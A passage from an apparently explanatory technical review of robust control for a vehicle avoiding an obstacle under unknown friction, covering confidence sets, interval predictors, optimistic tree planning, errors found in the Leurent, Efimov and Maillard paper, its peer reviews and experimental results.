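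For example, with totals of 8 and 10 and λ = 2, nature uses the first simulator with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The algorithm computes these weights only for states that come up in a simulation, so it doesn't need a table of all states. It returns an average of all the estimates, with more weight on later rounds.

This works with features because the first task contains no minimum. With both policies fixed, the task is ordinary policy evaluation, and least squares is stable there if it weights states by how often the simulation visits them. In the two-state example, if the model always moved to the second state, that state would get all the weight, and the fit would give 0.9c instead of 1.08c.

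To improve the controller's policy, the algorithm treats the Q-values at each state as the payoff table of a small game. Suppose going left is worth 2 under the first simulator and 8 under the second, and going right is worth 8 and 2. Always choosing the same side guarantees only 2, but choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected value of 5. The algorithm adopts the mixture with the highest guaranteed value at every state, evaluates the new policy against nature's best reply, and repeats.

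Li and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε², both for evaluating a policy and for finding a near-optimal one, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many samples. No method can improve on this rate, because problems without an ambiguity set already require it. The bound holds with high probability and doesn't depend on a number of cells. Li and colleagues believe their method is the first computationally feasible one with an optimal guarantee of this kind for robust problems on continuous states.

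### What the guarantee requires

The rate omits large constants. The theorem on policy improvement uses a number D ≥ 1, which measures how strongly a policy can concentrate the system's visits in regions the initial distribution rarely covers. To find a policy within ε of the best, the algorithm evaluates each policy to within (1 − γ)²ε/(16D²). For γ = 0.9 and the best case, D = 1, this is ε/1,600, which requires about 2.56 million times as many samples as an evaluation to within ε.

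If the features can't represent the values exactly, the error guarantee also has a minimum that more data can't reduce. When the features' largest error is e, this minimum is 8e/(1 − γ) for evaluating a policy, or 80e for γ = 0.9. For finding a good policy, it is 128D²e/(1 − γ)³, or at least 128,000e for the same γ. The total reward can't exceed 10 at this γ, so the second guarantee is uninformative unless the features are accurate to about 0.00008 everywhere. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the paper includes no experiments.

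The theorems also assume finitely many controls and a reward between 0 and 1, which fit the running example. But the reward must also be continuous, which rules out the drop to 0 at the obstacle's edge. The contraction inequality would still hold with such a jump, but the proof needs continuity to show that the worst-case weights and the best control exist at every state and that the updated value function stays continuous.

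A designer can satisfy the continuity requirement by letting the reward fade to 0 over the last 0.1 before the obstacle. The new reward is nowhere higher than the original, so any value guaranteed under it is also guaranteed under the original. The drawbacks are that the system stays somewhat farther from the obstacle and the features have to reproduce a steep slope in the reward. For collision rewards, limited feature accuracy is therefore a more serious problem than the continuity requirement.

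Another assumption is that the influence of the starting state fades over time, whichever policies the controller and nature follow. A vehicle on an open plane violates this if it always pushes to the right, because it keeps moving away and never settles into a stable pattern of visits. The running example would need walls or regular restarts for the theorem to apply.

Rectangularity lets the worst-case dynamics change at every step. This is realistic for a drone in changing wind, one of the examples that Li and colleagues give. But when friction stays constant throughout a run, the method guards against changes that can't occur.

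## Avoiding an obstacle with unknown friction: estimating the dynamics and bounding future states

At each step, the 2020 algorithm of Leurent, Efimov and Maillard finds which friction coefficients still fit the measurements. It then bounds the positions and velocities that a planned sequence of controls could produce. Neither stage needs a grid. The planner, which the next section covers, uses these bounds to score each plan.

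### Learning two numbers instead of sixteen

The vehicle's state matrix has 16 entries, but the designer knows the physics well enough to fill in all but two. The matrix is a known part plus unknown coefficients times known matrices, which Leurent and colleagues call features:

A(θ) = A + θ_xφ_x + θ_yφ_y

A contains two 1s, which set the rate of change of position equal to velocity. The features φ_x and φ_y each contain a single −1, where friction acts on the corresponding velocity. Control engineers call this structured uncertainty, because the unknown friction enters the dynamics only through these known entries.

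The controller observes the state exactly and its rate of change with some noise. Subtracting the known terms from the measured rate leaves a linear regression. In the x direction it is

measured acceleration − u_x = −θ_x v_x + noise

At speed 1 under a force of 1, a measured acceleration of 0.3 suggests a friction coefficient of 0.7. To combine many readings, the algorithm uses regularised least squares. It picks the θ that minimises the squared errors, weighted by the noise level, plus a small penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the estimate from running off when data are scarce. With Φₙ for the matrix whose columns are the features times the state at step n, yₙ for the measured rate minus the known terms, and M for the noise covariance, the solution is

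θ_N = G⁻¹ Σ Φₙ′M⁻¹yₙ, where G = Σ Φₙ′M⁻¹Φₙ + λI

The matrix G measures how much information the data contain about each unknown. If the noise in each acceleration has variance s² and is independent between the two directions, G is diagonal. Its entry for θ_x is then the sum of v_x²/s² over all readings, plus λ.

### The confidence ellipsoid

With probability at least 1 − ε, the true θ lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

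(θ − θ_N)′G(θ − θ_N) ≤ β², where β = √(2 ln(1/ε) + ln(det G/λᵈ)) + S√(λd)

Here d is the number of unknowns and S is a known limit on the size of each. The square root accounts for the noise, and the last term accounts for the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The proof covers all steps of the run at once, which matters because the algorithm recomputes the set every time it replans.

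The main text puts S√(λd) inside the square root, but the proof in the appendix derives it outside, as above. The main text's version makes the ellipsoid too small for any reasonable ε. The list of experimental settings gives the error probability as 0.9, which, taken literally, would allow the set to miss the true friction 90% of the time. The algorithm's listing labels the same symbol the "confidence level", so 0.9 probably means a confidence of 90%.

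The next step, which encloses the ellipsoid in a cube, contains a more serious discrepancy. The ellipsoid extends β/√g from its centre along an axis where G has eigenvalue g, so it extends furthest along the axis with the smallest eigenvalue, g_min. A cube that contains it therefore needs a half-width of β/√g_min. The paper instead gives √(β/g_max), which uses the largest eigenvalue and puts β under the root. The published proceedings version also uses the largest eigenvalue.

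Suppose the vehicle takes 50 readings at v_x = 1 and v_y = 0.2, with s = 0.1, λ = 1, S = 1 and ε = 0.1. The diagonal entries of G are then 5,001 and 201, and β is 5.71, or 4.45 with the misplaced root.

| Enclosing box | Half-width for θ_x | Half-width for θ_y |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the ellipsoid, as in the paper's appendix | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Cube with the smallest eigenvalue | 0.40 | 0.40 |
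| Cube as printed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If the noise is Gaussian, the estimate of θ_y has a standard error of 0.07, so the printed box would contain the true θ_y only about a third of the time. The formula is probably a slip, because the paper's later bounds and the poster by Leurent and colleagues both use g_min. But anyone who implements the printed version loses the safety guarantee.

The corners of the box give corner matrices, and every plausible state matrix is a weighted average of them. Geometers call such a set a polytope:

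A(θ) = A_N + Σ αᵢΔAᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

A_N is the matrix for the current estimate, and each ΔAᵢ is the deviation from A_N at one corner. There are 2ᵈ corners for d unknowns, so there are four when two parameters are unknown.

### What shrinks the set

Motion shrinks the set, because friction can't be estimated from data on a vehicle at rest. In the example above, the vehicle moves five times as fast along x as along y, and its friction estimate is five times as precise along x.

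To prove how fast the set shrinks, Leurent and colleagues assume persistent excitation, meaning that every reading after some point carries a minimum amount of information about every unknown. For the vehicle, this requires that neither velocity come close to zero. Under this assumption, β²/g_min falls in proportion to (log N)/N, so the width of the set falls roughly as 1/√N. *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020), a companion paper on stabilisation, assumes only that every time window of a fixed length carries enough information.

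The regression also assumes independent noise with mean zero, whereas the prediction stage allows any disturbance within its bounds. A steady headwind can stay within those bounds, but its mean is not zero. If the true friction is 0.7 and a headwind of 0.05 acts on a vehicle at speed 1, the estimate settles at 0.75. The set of possible friction values then shrinks around 0.75 and eventually excludes 0.7.

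The companion paper assumes only that the noise is bounded, which covers the headwind, so its error bound doesn't shrink to zero with more data. The method intersects each new set with all the earlier ones, so the set can shrink but never grow.

The designer can also change the size of the set directly through ε. In his thesis, Leurent describes this as the way to tune how conservative the controller is. A larger ε gives a smaller set and less conservative plans, but it also raises the chance that the set excludes the true dynamics.

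### Predicting with interval arithmetic

An interval predictor is a pair of equations for a lower bound x_lo and an upper bound x_hi on the state. It has to satisfy the inclusion property

x_lo(t) ≤ x(t) ≤ x_hi(t) at all future times t

for each entry of the state, for every θ in the set and for every disturbance within its bounds. For the vehicle, the two bounds describe a box with eight numbers.

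Leurent and colleagues compare two predictors on a system with one state variable:

dx/dt = −θx + w, with θ between 1 and 2 and w between −0.05 and 0.05

This system is stable for every allowed θ, and in the long run x stays within ±0.05. The simple predictor, which comes from earlier work by Efimov and co-authors, applies interval arithmetic to the right-hand side. It finds the lowest value that −θx can take for any θ and any x in the current interval, and uses it as the rate of change of the lower bound. It treats the upper bound in the same way. Once the interval contains zero, this gives

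dx_lo/dt = −2x_hi − 0.05 and dx_hi/dt = −2x_lo + 0.05

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the width grows at a rate of twice its current value plus 0.1, or roughly like exp(2t). This happens because the predictor moves the lower bound down using the friction at the upper bound. A state at the lower bound is negative, so friction would actually push it up, towards zero.

### The improved predictor

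Leurent, Efimov and colleagues (2019), in *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, avoid most of this mismatch by applying the central matrix A_N to each bound separately. They use interval arithmetic only for the deviations from it. If M⁺ stands for the positive entries of a matrix or vector and M⁻ for the sizes of its negative entries, with zeros elsewhere, the equations are

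dx_lo/dt = A_N x_lo − ΔA₊x_lo⁻ − ΔA₋x_hi⁺ + Bu + D⁺w_lo − D⁻w_hi

dx_hi/dt = A_N x_hi + ΔA₊x_hi⁺ + ΔA₋x_lo⁻ + Bu + D⁺w_hi − D⁻w_lo

The matrices ΔA₊ and ΔA₋ are the sums of ΔAᵢ⁺ and ΔAᵢ⁻ over all corners. In the scalar example, A_N is −1.5 and both sums are 0.5. Once the interval contains zero, its midpoint decays to 0 at rate 1.5 and its width approaches 0.2 at rate 0.5, so the bounds settle at ±0.1, twice the true range.

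The set can be centred on a value other than the estimate. In the 2019 paper, Leurent and colleagues put the central matrix at the fast-decay end of a similar example. Here, the central value would be −2, with deviations between 0 and 1. ΔA₋ is then zero, so each bound depends only on itself, and the interval settles at exactly ±0.05. All three predictors in the table start at x = 1.

| Time | Simple | Improved, centred at −1.5 | Improved, centred at −2 |
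|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 to 1.05 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 2 | −6.7 to 6.7 | −0.10 to 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| 5 | −2,723 to 2,723 | −0.11 to 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| Long run | no limit | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

With two unknown friction coefficients, the sums over corners count each coefficient's deviation twice, because each coefficient is high at two of the four corners and low at the other two. For friction between 0.5 and 1 in both directions, with the centre at 0.75, the width of a velocity interval that contains zero grows like exp(0.25t), so the improved predictor is unstable even though the velocities themselves are stable.

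Using the largest entry among the corners, instead of adding the entries up, fixes this. The bound is still safe because the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and the excess width now shrinks at rate 0.25. More data would also help, since the summed version becomes stable once the half-width of the friction range falls below about 0.19.

The 2019 paper gives a test that can detect such instability in advance. The test is a set of linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can check. A predictor that passes keeps its intervals bounded under bounded disturbances. No predictor for the vehicle's full state can pass, because no restoring force acts on its position. A steady gust keeps pushing the vehicle further away, so correct position bounds must keep widening.

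### Why the matrix has to be Metzler

The proof of the inclusion property tracks the gap e = x_hi − x, whose rate of change is A_N e plus non-negative terms. If one entry of e falls to zero while the others are still positive, the corresponding diagonal entry of A_N multiplies zero, so only a negative off-diagonal entry of A_N could push that entry of e below zero. The predictor therefore requires A_N to be a Metzler matrix, meaning that all its off-diagonal entries are non-negative. The vehicle's matrix meets this condition for any friction because its only non-zero off-diagonal entries are the two 1s.

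A damped spring with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −2p − 3v violates this condition because the off-diagonal entry −2 is negative. In the coordinates z₁ = 2p + v and z₂ = p + v, the same system consists of two independent decays, at rates 1 and 2, so its matrix is diagonal. The predictor can run on z₁ and z₂ and convert the result back. The conversion loosens the bounds, since knowing z₁ and z₂ to within 0.1 gives the position only to within 0.2 and the velocity only to within 0.3.

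Leurent and colleagues say that suitable coordinates exist whenever A_N is diagonalisable. This claim is true if the eigenvalues are real, which they require in their driving experiment. With weaker damping, such as dv/dt = −2p − v, the spring oscillates and has complex eigenvalues. A two-row Metzler matrix always has real eigenvalues, and a fixed change of coordinates can't alter eigenvalues, so no such change can make this spring's matrix Metzler. The main text also requires the change of coordinates to be orthogonal, while the companion paper requires only that it be invertible.

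Researchers have since made this step more systematic for interval observers, which bound the current state from incoming measurements. *Systematic interval observer design for linear systems* (2024) constructs a fixed change of coordinates for linear systems with constant, known matrices. *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (2026) "Metzlerizes" a matrix by replacing its off-diagonal entries with their absolute values, and chooses the observer's gains to limit the resulting error.

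Such gains correct the bounds with each new measurement, but a planner has no future measurements. Without these corrections, the width of a Metzlerized predictor's bounds for the first spring above grows like exp(0.56t), although the spring itself comes to rest.

### Where the remaining slack comes from

Even the best interval predictor loses some information because it bounds the state with a box. Suppose the ground has the same unknown friction in both directions, between 0.5 and 1, and the vehicle starts from rest under an equal push along x and y. Without gusts, it must stay on the 45-degree line. After 2 time units it is somewhere on the segment from (1.14, 1.14) to (1.47, 1.47). The box is the square with that segment as its diagonal, so an obstacle near either of the other two corners appears reachable when it isn't. With separate friction coefficients, as in the running example,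 the vehicle can reach all four corners, and the box of positions loses nothing in this manoeuvre.

The second loss is often larger. Leurent and colleagues note that their predictor treats the constant θ as if it could change at every moment, a relaxation similar to rectangularity in robust dynamic programming. This may cause no loss under a steady push, because the same friction value is the worst one throughout, but it matters when the vehicle reverses direction. Suppose the vehicle starts from rest at 0 and, without gusts, pushes right with force 1 for 2 time units, then left for 4.

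| Assumption about friction between 0.5 and 1 | Possible final positions |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.05 to −0.88 |
| Varies only within one of ten slices of width 0.05 | −1.15 to −0.77 |
| Varies freely | −2.12 to −0.03 |

The rightmost position in the last row requires low friction while the vehicle moves right and high friction as soon as it moves left. No surface in this example behaves that way, but the best interval predictor still returns exactly this range, which is 12 times as wide as the true one. Replanning from each measured state limits the effect of this overestimate.

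The middle row shows a remedy in which the designer splits the friction range into slices, runs one predictor for each, and combines the results. Ten slices remove most of the excess but require ten times the computation, or a hundred times with ten slices in each of two directions.

### Sampling whole models

More recently, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to nonlinear systems in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. They argue that propagating uncertainty one step at a time is inherently too cautious, because it can't account for an unknown that stays fixed. They model the unknown part of the dynamics as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, fitted to data. Unlike Leurent and colleagues, they don't need to know which features the unknown coefficients multiply.

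The method draws many complete functions from this distribution and simulates the planned controls under each. With enough draws, at least one function is within a chosen tolerance of the true dynamics everywhere, with high probability. The method surrounds each simulated path with a tube that allows for the tolerance and bounded disturbances, and the tubes together contain the true path. Only the small remaining error propagates from one step to the next. In simulations, Prajapat and colleagues compared the method with an earlier robust method on a car model and then used it to control a pendulum.

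The guarantee depends on a known limit on how irregular the true function is and a Lipschitz condition on the dynamics, both of which a designer may find hard to verify. It can also require many samples, roughly ln(2/ε) × eᶜ for an error probability ε, where c combines the effect of the data with a term that grows as the tolerance shrinks. With ε = 0.1, this is about 440 samples for c = 5 and 66,000 for c = 10. An interval predictor for the vehicle needs only eight equations per plan, a large advantage for a planner comparing many plans at every step.

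## Avoiding an obstacle with unknown friction: planning on a bounded reward

For any sequence of controls, the interval predictor returns, for each future step, a box that contains the vehicle. The planner uses these boxes to score the sequence, then searches for a sequence with a high score.

### Scoring a plan by the worst point in each box

Leurent and colleagues define the pessimistic reward at step n as the lowest reward anywhere in that step's box. The surrogate value of a plan u is the discounted sum of these:

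Vˢ(u) = Σ γⁿR_min,n(u), where R_min,n(u) = min of R(x) over x_lo,n ≤ x ≤ x_hi,n

Suppose again that the goal is at (4, 0) and that a round obstacle of radius 0.5 sits at (2, 0). At some step, the predictor places the vehicle between 1.6 and 2 along x and between 0.6 and 0.9 along y. This box is clear of the obstacle, so its worst point is the corner farthest from the goal, where the reward is 0.28. If the friction were less certain and the box reached down to y = 0.4, it would overlap the obstacle and the pessimistic reward would be 0. Planning on the pessimistic reward therefore favours leaving more room when the friction is less certain, and lets the vehicle pass closer once the box shrinks, even though the reward has no term for a safety margin.

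The reward in this example is easy to minimise over a box. The planner checks whether the box overlaps the obstacle and, if it doesn't, evaluates the reward at the farthest corner. Minimising a reward of arbitrary shape can be hard, so in practice the method is limited to bounded rewards that the designer knows how to minimise over a box.

### Why the score is a guarantee

Take any plan u, any θ in the confidence set C and any disturbance within its bounds. The true state xₙ lies in the box at every step, so R(xₙ) is at least R_min,n(u). Multiplying by γⁿ and adding up the steps gives a total of at least Vˢ(u). This holds for every allowed θ and w, including the worst ones, so Vʳ(u) ≥ Vˢ(u). The true value V(u) is the expected total under the true θ, averaged over disturbances. If C contains the true θ, that average can't be lower than the minimum. So, with probability at least 1 − ε,

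Vˢ(u) ≤ Vʳ(u) ≤ V(u)

The proof does not depend on the shape of R, which may be discontinuous anywhere. In the running example, the reward is positive everywhere outside the obstacle, so a positive pessimistic reward at step n guarantees that the vehicle is clear of the obstacle at that step. Leurent and colleagues conclude that a plan that avoids all collisions under the surrogate also avoids them on the real system.

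That conclusion covers only the sampling times, because the sum doesn't include the states between them. With friction of 0.5, the vehicle can reach a speed of 2 along each axis and cross an obstacle of width 1 in half a time unit. If the steps are longer than that, the vehicle can pass through the obstacle between two samples that are both clear of it. The predictor's equations run in continuous time, so a designer can rule this out by also checking the boxes between steps.

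The surrogate can be much lower than the robust value, partly because of the slack in the boxes and partly because the method adds up the worst reward at each step even when no single friction value produces all of them. Suppose that with low friction the vehicle reaches the goal at step 3 and overshoots at step 4, earning 1 and then 0.5, while with high friction it earns 0.5 and then 1. Ignoring discounting, it earns 1.5 over the two steps in either case, but the surrogate is only 1 because the worst reward at each step is 0.5.

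### Searching a tree of plans

Dynamic programming doesn't apply directly here because the state is continuous and the pessimistic reward depends on all the controls so far, which determine the size of the box. A designer could treat the eight numbers that describe the box as a larger state, but a grid with 50 points per axis would have 39 trillion points.

Leurent and colleagues instead use an algorithm from Hren and Munos's *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems* (2008) that explores possible plans as a tree. The root is the current state, and each branch adds one of the four forces, so a node at depth h represents a plan of h steps. Expanding a node means simulating its four continuations. The size of the tree depends on the number of actions, not on a grid of states. In *Optimistic planning for Markov decision processes*, Buşoniu and Munos attribute a surge of interest in such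 planning methods to this relative independence from the size of the state space.

At each round, the algorithm expands the leaf with the highest upper bound on its value. For a plan a of length h, the bound is

B(a) = Σ γⁿR_min,n(a) + γʰ/(1 − γ), summing over n = 0, …, h − 1

The first part is the reward the plan has already secured, and the second is what all later steps would add if each earned the maximum reward of 1.

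For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and there are only two actions, left and right. Left earns 0.5 at the first step and right earns 0.2, so their bounds are 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 and 0.2 + 9 = 9.2. The algorithm expands left and finds that its two continuations earn 0 (a possible collision) and 0.3, which gives them bounds of 8.6 and 8.87. Both are below 9.2, so the algorithm expands right next. It returns to left if the bounds on right's continuations fall below 8.87. When the budget runs out, it recommends the first action of the deepest branch it has explored.

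The paper's formula for this bound omits the factors γⁿ, although a later formula for several models includes them. Without these factors in the sum, a reward of 0.3 per step would make the bound start to rise with depth after 12 steps, and the search could follow a single branch forever.

The planner uses optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle that some learned regulators also use and that *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) applies to planning. But this planner is optimistic only about plans it hasn't simulated yet, and it remains pessimistic about friction and gusts. A mistake therefore wastes some computation but doesn't put the vehicle at risk.

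The pessimistic rewards also account for all the randomness, so each plan has one fixed score and a planner for deterministic systems is enough. But random rewards need not make planning much harder. *Open Loop Optimistic Planning* (Bubeck and Munos) analyses a version of the planner for random rewards and obtains the same rate as the deterministic algorithm, up to logarithmic factors, unless near-optimal plans are very rare.

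### What boundedness buys

The planner can use the term γʰ/(1 − γ) because no reward exceeds 1. Without an upper limit on rewards, it could never rule out that an unexplored branch was better.

Because the reward also has a lower limit of 0, a plan of h steps guarantees at least the reward it has secured so far. The negative of a quadratic cost, treated as a reward, has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. The planner could still search optimistically by always extending the plan with the lowest cost so far, but it couldn't bound the loss from stopping early, because the cost after the end of the plan could be arbitrarily large. The LQR avoids this problem because its value function x′Px includes all future cost.

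The limits also have to be reasonably tight. If the true rewards never exceed 0.3 but the designer only knows that they are below 1, every bound on the unseen future is more than three times too high. The search needs 11 or 12 extra steps of discounting to make up for this, and until then it hardly distinguishes between branches. The running example has this problem whenever the vehicle is far from the goal, because the bound assumes a reward of 1 from the next step onwards. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, by Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, presents a planner that adapts to unknown ranges of reward and noise, whereas the method of Bubeck and Munos needs these ranges in advance.

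A designer who knows the vehicle's top speed could also tighten the bound by computing the earliest time the vehicle could reach the goal. This resembles A*, the standard shortest-path algorithm, which adds an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance to the distance covered so far. *Planification Optimiste pour Systèmes Déterministes* (Hren, 2012) compares optimistic planning with A*.

### How far 100 expansions reach

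In the 2020 experiments, the planner expands 100 nodes per decision. If it expanded them level by level, it would complete depth 3 after 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 expansions, and the next level would need another 256. The proof bounds the loss by γᵈ/(1 − γ), where d is the depth of the deepest expanded node. For d = 3, this bound is 7.3 out of a possible 10. Including the rewards of the simulated fourth steps would lower the bound to 6.6, which is still a very weak guarantee.

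The optimistic search does better if it can ignore most branches. Some leaf of the tree always lies on the best plan, and the bound B at that leaf is at least the optimal value. The algorithm picks the leaf with the highest B, so the bound there is also at least the optimal value. B exceeds the reward secured so far by exactly γʰ/(1 − γ), so the algorithm only expands nodes whose value is within γʰ/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

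The number of such near-optimal nodes at depth h grows roughly as κʰ, where κ lies between 1 and the number of actions. After K expansions, the loss shrinks as K^(−log(1/γ)/log κ). The next table assumes exactly κʰ such nodes at each depth and γ = 0.9.

| Near-optimal branches per node (κ) | Deepest level after 100 expansions | Bound on the loss, out of 10 | Budget needed to halve a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
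| 4 (all of them) | 3 | 7.3 | × 9,100 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.9 | × 96 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4.3 | × 14 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 2.1 | × 3.3 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.0003 | 7 more expansions |

Halving the bound always takes about 6.6 more levels, since 0.9^6.6 is about one half. With κ = 4, each level takes four times as much computation as the one before, so halving the bound multiplies the computation by 4^6.6, or about 9,100. The rate is polynomial, but the exponent for κ = 4 is only 0.076, so the bound shrinks very slowly as computation increases.

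The number of expansions the search needs depends on how quickly the rewards separate good plans from bad ones. If one action earns 1 at every step and the other three earn 0, the bound on the best branch never falls below 10, and the search goes straight down it. If instead the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, all leaves at the same depth have the same bound until the search finds the goal, so it has to try them level by level. A goal eight steps away lies among 65,536 sequences, far more than 100 expansions can cover. The running example's reward, 1/(1 + distance), is more helpful because it increases with every step in the right direction.

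The choice of passing the obstacle on the left or the right does little harm to the search, because the planner makes it only once. It doubles the number of good plans but doesn't change how fast that number grows. Reordering the same forces is a bigger problem, because pushing up and then right leads to nearly the same place as pushing right and then up. There are about a million sequences of ten diagonal pushes, but they would lead to only 121 distinct outcomes if the order made no difference. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, by Leurent and Maillard, studies how much a planner gains by merging similar states. The robust planner could merge two plans only if they led to similar boxes as well as similar positions.

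In a jury report on Hren's thesis, Chaib-draa notes that, according to its bounds, optimistic planning can't do worse than uniform planning and sometimes does better. But Leurent and Maillard (2019) point out that UCT, a widely used form of Monte-Carlo tree search, can perform much worse than uniform planning when a narrow optimal path lies within a branch that otherwise looks poor. A path through a gap between two obstacles has this structure.

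The planner can choose from only four forces. Leurent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing from a short list loses some performance, and they suggest a more varied set of low-level controllers. But a longer list makes the search shallower for the same number of expansions. With nine forces (adding zero in each direction), 100 expansions cover only depth 2, and the uniform bound rises to 8.1. Hren also found the planner sensitive to the number of actions and tried a version for continuous actions. That version requires a Lipschitz constant for the system, which he found difficult to estimate in his experiments.

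### The second guarantee and its conditions

The lower bound holds for any plan, but it doesn't say whether the plan is any good. A planner that is so cautious that every surrogate value is 0 still satisfies it. Leurent and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which compares the plan found after K expansions, a_K, with an optimal plan a*:

V(a*) − Vˢ(a_K) ≤ Δ_w + O(β²/g_min) + O(K^(−log(1/γ)/log κ))

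The constant Δ_w is the loss from preparing for gusts, and more data does not reduce it. The second term comes from the uncertainty about θ, with β and g_min as in the confidence ellipsoid. The third is the planning error from the table above.

This theorem requires a Lipschitz reward and a stability condition, which ensures that the predicted intervals stay bounded. Leurent and colleagues say in their talk that the stability condition is hard to check in advance, because it depends on matrices that the algorithm produces as it runs. They add that the second term need not shrink to zero, since a pessimistic planner doesn't explore on purpose. A corollary resolves both problems by assuming persistent excitation. The stability condition then applies to the true system, and the second term falls as (log N)/N after N observations.

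The running example doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. Its reward isn't Lipschitz because it jumps at the obstacle's edge. The stability condition fails because no restoring force acts on the vehicle's position under the four constant forces. Persistent excitation is unlikely to last, because a vehicle that has to stay near the goal must repeatedly slow down or turn. Of the two guarantees, only the lower bound covers the obstacle task. Fading the reward to 0 before the obstacle would make it Lipschitz but wouldn't fix the other two problems.

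The second term also needs a correction. The published proof bounds the width of the predicted interval by a multiple of the range of the disturbances. If a vehicle starts at speed 1 and coasts with friction between 0.5 and 1 and no gusts, the range of the disturbances is zero, so the proof implies that the predicted velocity interval has no width. But after one time unit the speed could be anything from 0.37 to 0.61. The proof is wrong to bound the effect of the unknown friction by the current width of the interval. At the start, both bounds equal the measured state, so the width is zero, but the friction already affects a moving vehicle.

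A repaired proof would need a bound on the size of the state, and the second term would become proportional to β/√g_min rather than to its square. With persistent excitation, the term would then shrink as √((log N)/N), so a hundred times as much data would reduce it to roughly a tenth instead of a hundredth. It would still tend to zero as N grows, so the corollary's main conclusion would still hold.

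### What the reviewers questioned

The peer reviews of the paper by Leurent and colleagues are public, and the most critical one focuses on the second theorem. The reviewer objected that the theorem assumed persistent excitation, whereas such finite-sample analyses usually prove from the system's inputs that the data will be informative. The reviewer also doubted that the result was a regret bound and asked how finite plans could support claims about an infinite sum of rewards. Finally, the reviewer objected that the submitted version counted only finitely many events to argue that the disturbances stay within bounds with high probability, although the disturbances act continuously.

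The published paper differs on each of these points. It now assumes persistent excitation only in the corollary, and it assumes known bounds on the disturbances. The abstract uses the term "suboptimality analysis", while the project page by Leurent and colleagues still has the older "regret analysis". The planning error already covers the rewards that come after a finite plan ends. The reviewer thought it was borderline whether the changes needed another round of review, but raised the score.

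Another reviewer wanted a comparison with other methods, and the final version compares its method with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The meta-review of the paper by Leurent and colleagues says that the authors' response cleared up remaining uncertainties and recommends acceptance. None of the reviews mentions the mistakes in the interval width or in the cube around the confidence ellipsoid. One reviewer said they hadn't been able to verify all the mathematics.

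### A reward of zero is not a prohibition

The lower bound protects the vehicle from collisions that the planner doesn't predict, but the planner can still choose a plan that includes a collision.

Suppose the vehicle earns 1 for every step at the goal and 0 everywhere else, including inside the obstacle. It can reach the goal in five steps by driving through the obstacle or in eight by going round. With γ = 0.9, the two plans are worth

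0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9) = 5.90 and 0.9⁸/(1 − 0.9) = 4.30

The planner should drive through the obstacle. No error in the model is involved, and the lower bound holds for both plans.

The running example's reward penalises collisions more heavily, because the vehicle also earns reward on the way. Beside the obstacle, at (2, 1), it would earn 0.31 per step, so it loses about that much for a step inside the obstacle, or for one where the box merely touches it. If a detour would reduce the reward by more than 0.31, the planner chooses the route with the possible collision, even though it has correctly identified the danger.

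One remedy is to penalise collisions. If the short route above is in collision only at step 3, a penalty of more than 2.2 makes the detour the better plan. But the required penalty depends on the length of the detour, and rises to 8.1 if the alternative is never to reach the goal. Penalties also allow negative rewards, so the secured reward of a partial plan is no longer a lower bound on its final value.

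Ending the run at the first collision keeps the rewards between 0 and 1. The plan through the obstacle then has value 0, and the detour has a higher value. The interval planner applies this rule by setting all pessimistic rewards to 0 from the first box that touches the obstacle. The lower bound remains valid for the new objective, because a real collision can't happen before a box touches the obstacle. However, ending the run only discourages collisions. A plan that receives 1 per step for five steps and then crashes has value 4.10, slightly more than the 4.00 from receiving 0.4 per step forever. To rule out collisions whatever the reward, the designer needs a hard constraint, which a later section covers.

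### Beyond the end of the plan

A plan can also be safe at every step and lead to an unavoidable crash after it ends. Suppose the friction is 0.5 and a four-step plan ends with the vehicle moving at 1.5 towards a long wall half a unit away. Under full braking, the vehicle needs about 0.76 units to stop. All four boxes are clear of the wall, so the surrogate value is good, but the vehicle will hit the wall whatever the planner does next.

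The search rule does nothing to prevent this, because it assigns the same future reward, γʰ/(1 − γ), to every plan of the same length, whether the vehicle ends up at rest in open space or about to hit something. Replanning helps only if the tree reaches far enough ahead to reveal the problem while the vehicle can still brake. A designer could require every plan to end in a state from which a known controller can keep the vehicle safe, but the 2020 method does not.

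Searching deeper has a drawback, because the boxes keep widening. Even if the controller knows that the friction is exactly 0.75, gusts with forces of up to 0.1 make the position box 2.3 wide after ten time units, more than twice the width of the obstacle. Most long plans that pass near the obstacle then appear to risk a collision, because a fixed sequence of forces can't include the corrections the vehicle would make after each gust. The general method allows low-level controllers of the form u = −Kx plus a constant, which would limit how much the boxes widen by building some correction into the plan.

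### The obstacle experiment

In the 2020 experiment, each controller ran 100 times with different random seeds. The oracle plans with the true friction. The nominal controller uses the same kind of planner with the estimated friction, so the difference between its results and the robust controller's comes from robustness alone. Leurent and colleagues say that no existing robust method applied to the task. The DQN receives simulated distance measurements to the obstacles and the location of the goal. It trained for 3,000 runs beforehand and collided in about 900.

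| Controller | Runs with a collision | Worst return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| Robust | 0% | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| Nominal | 4% | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| DQN | 6% | 1.7 | 12.3 |

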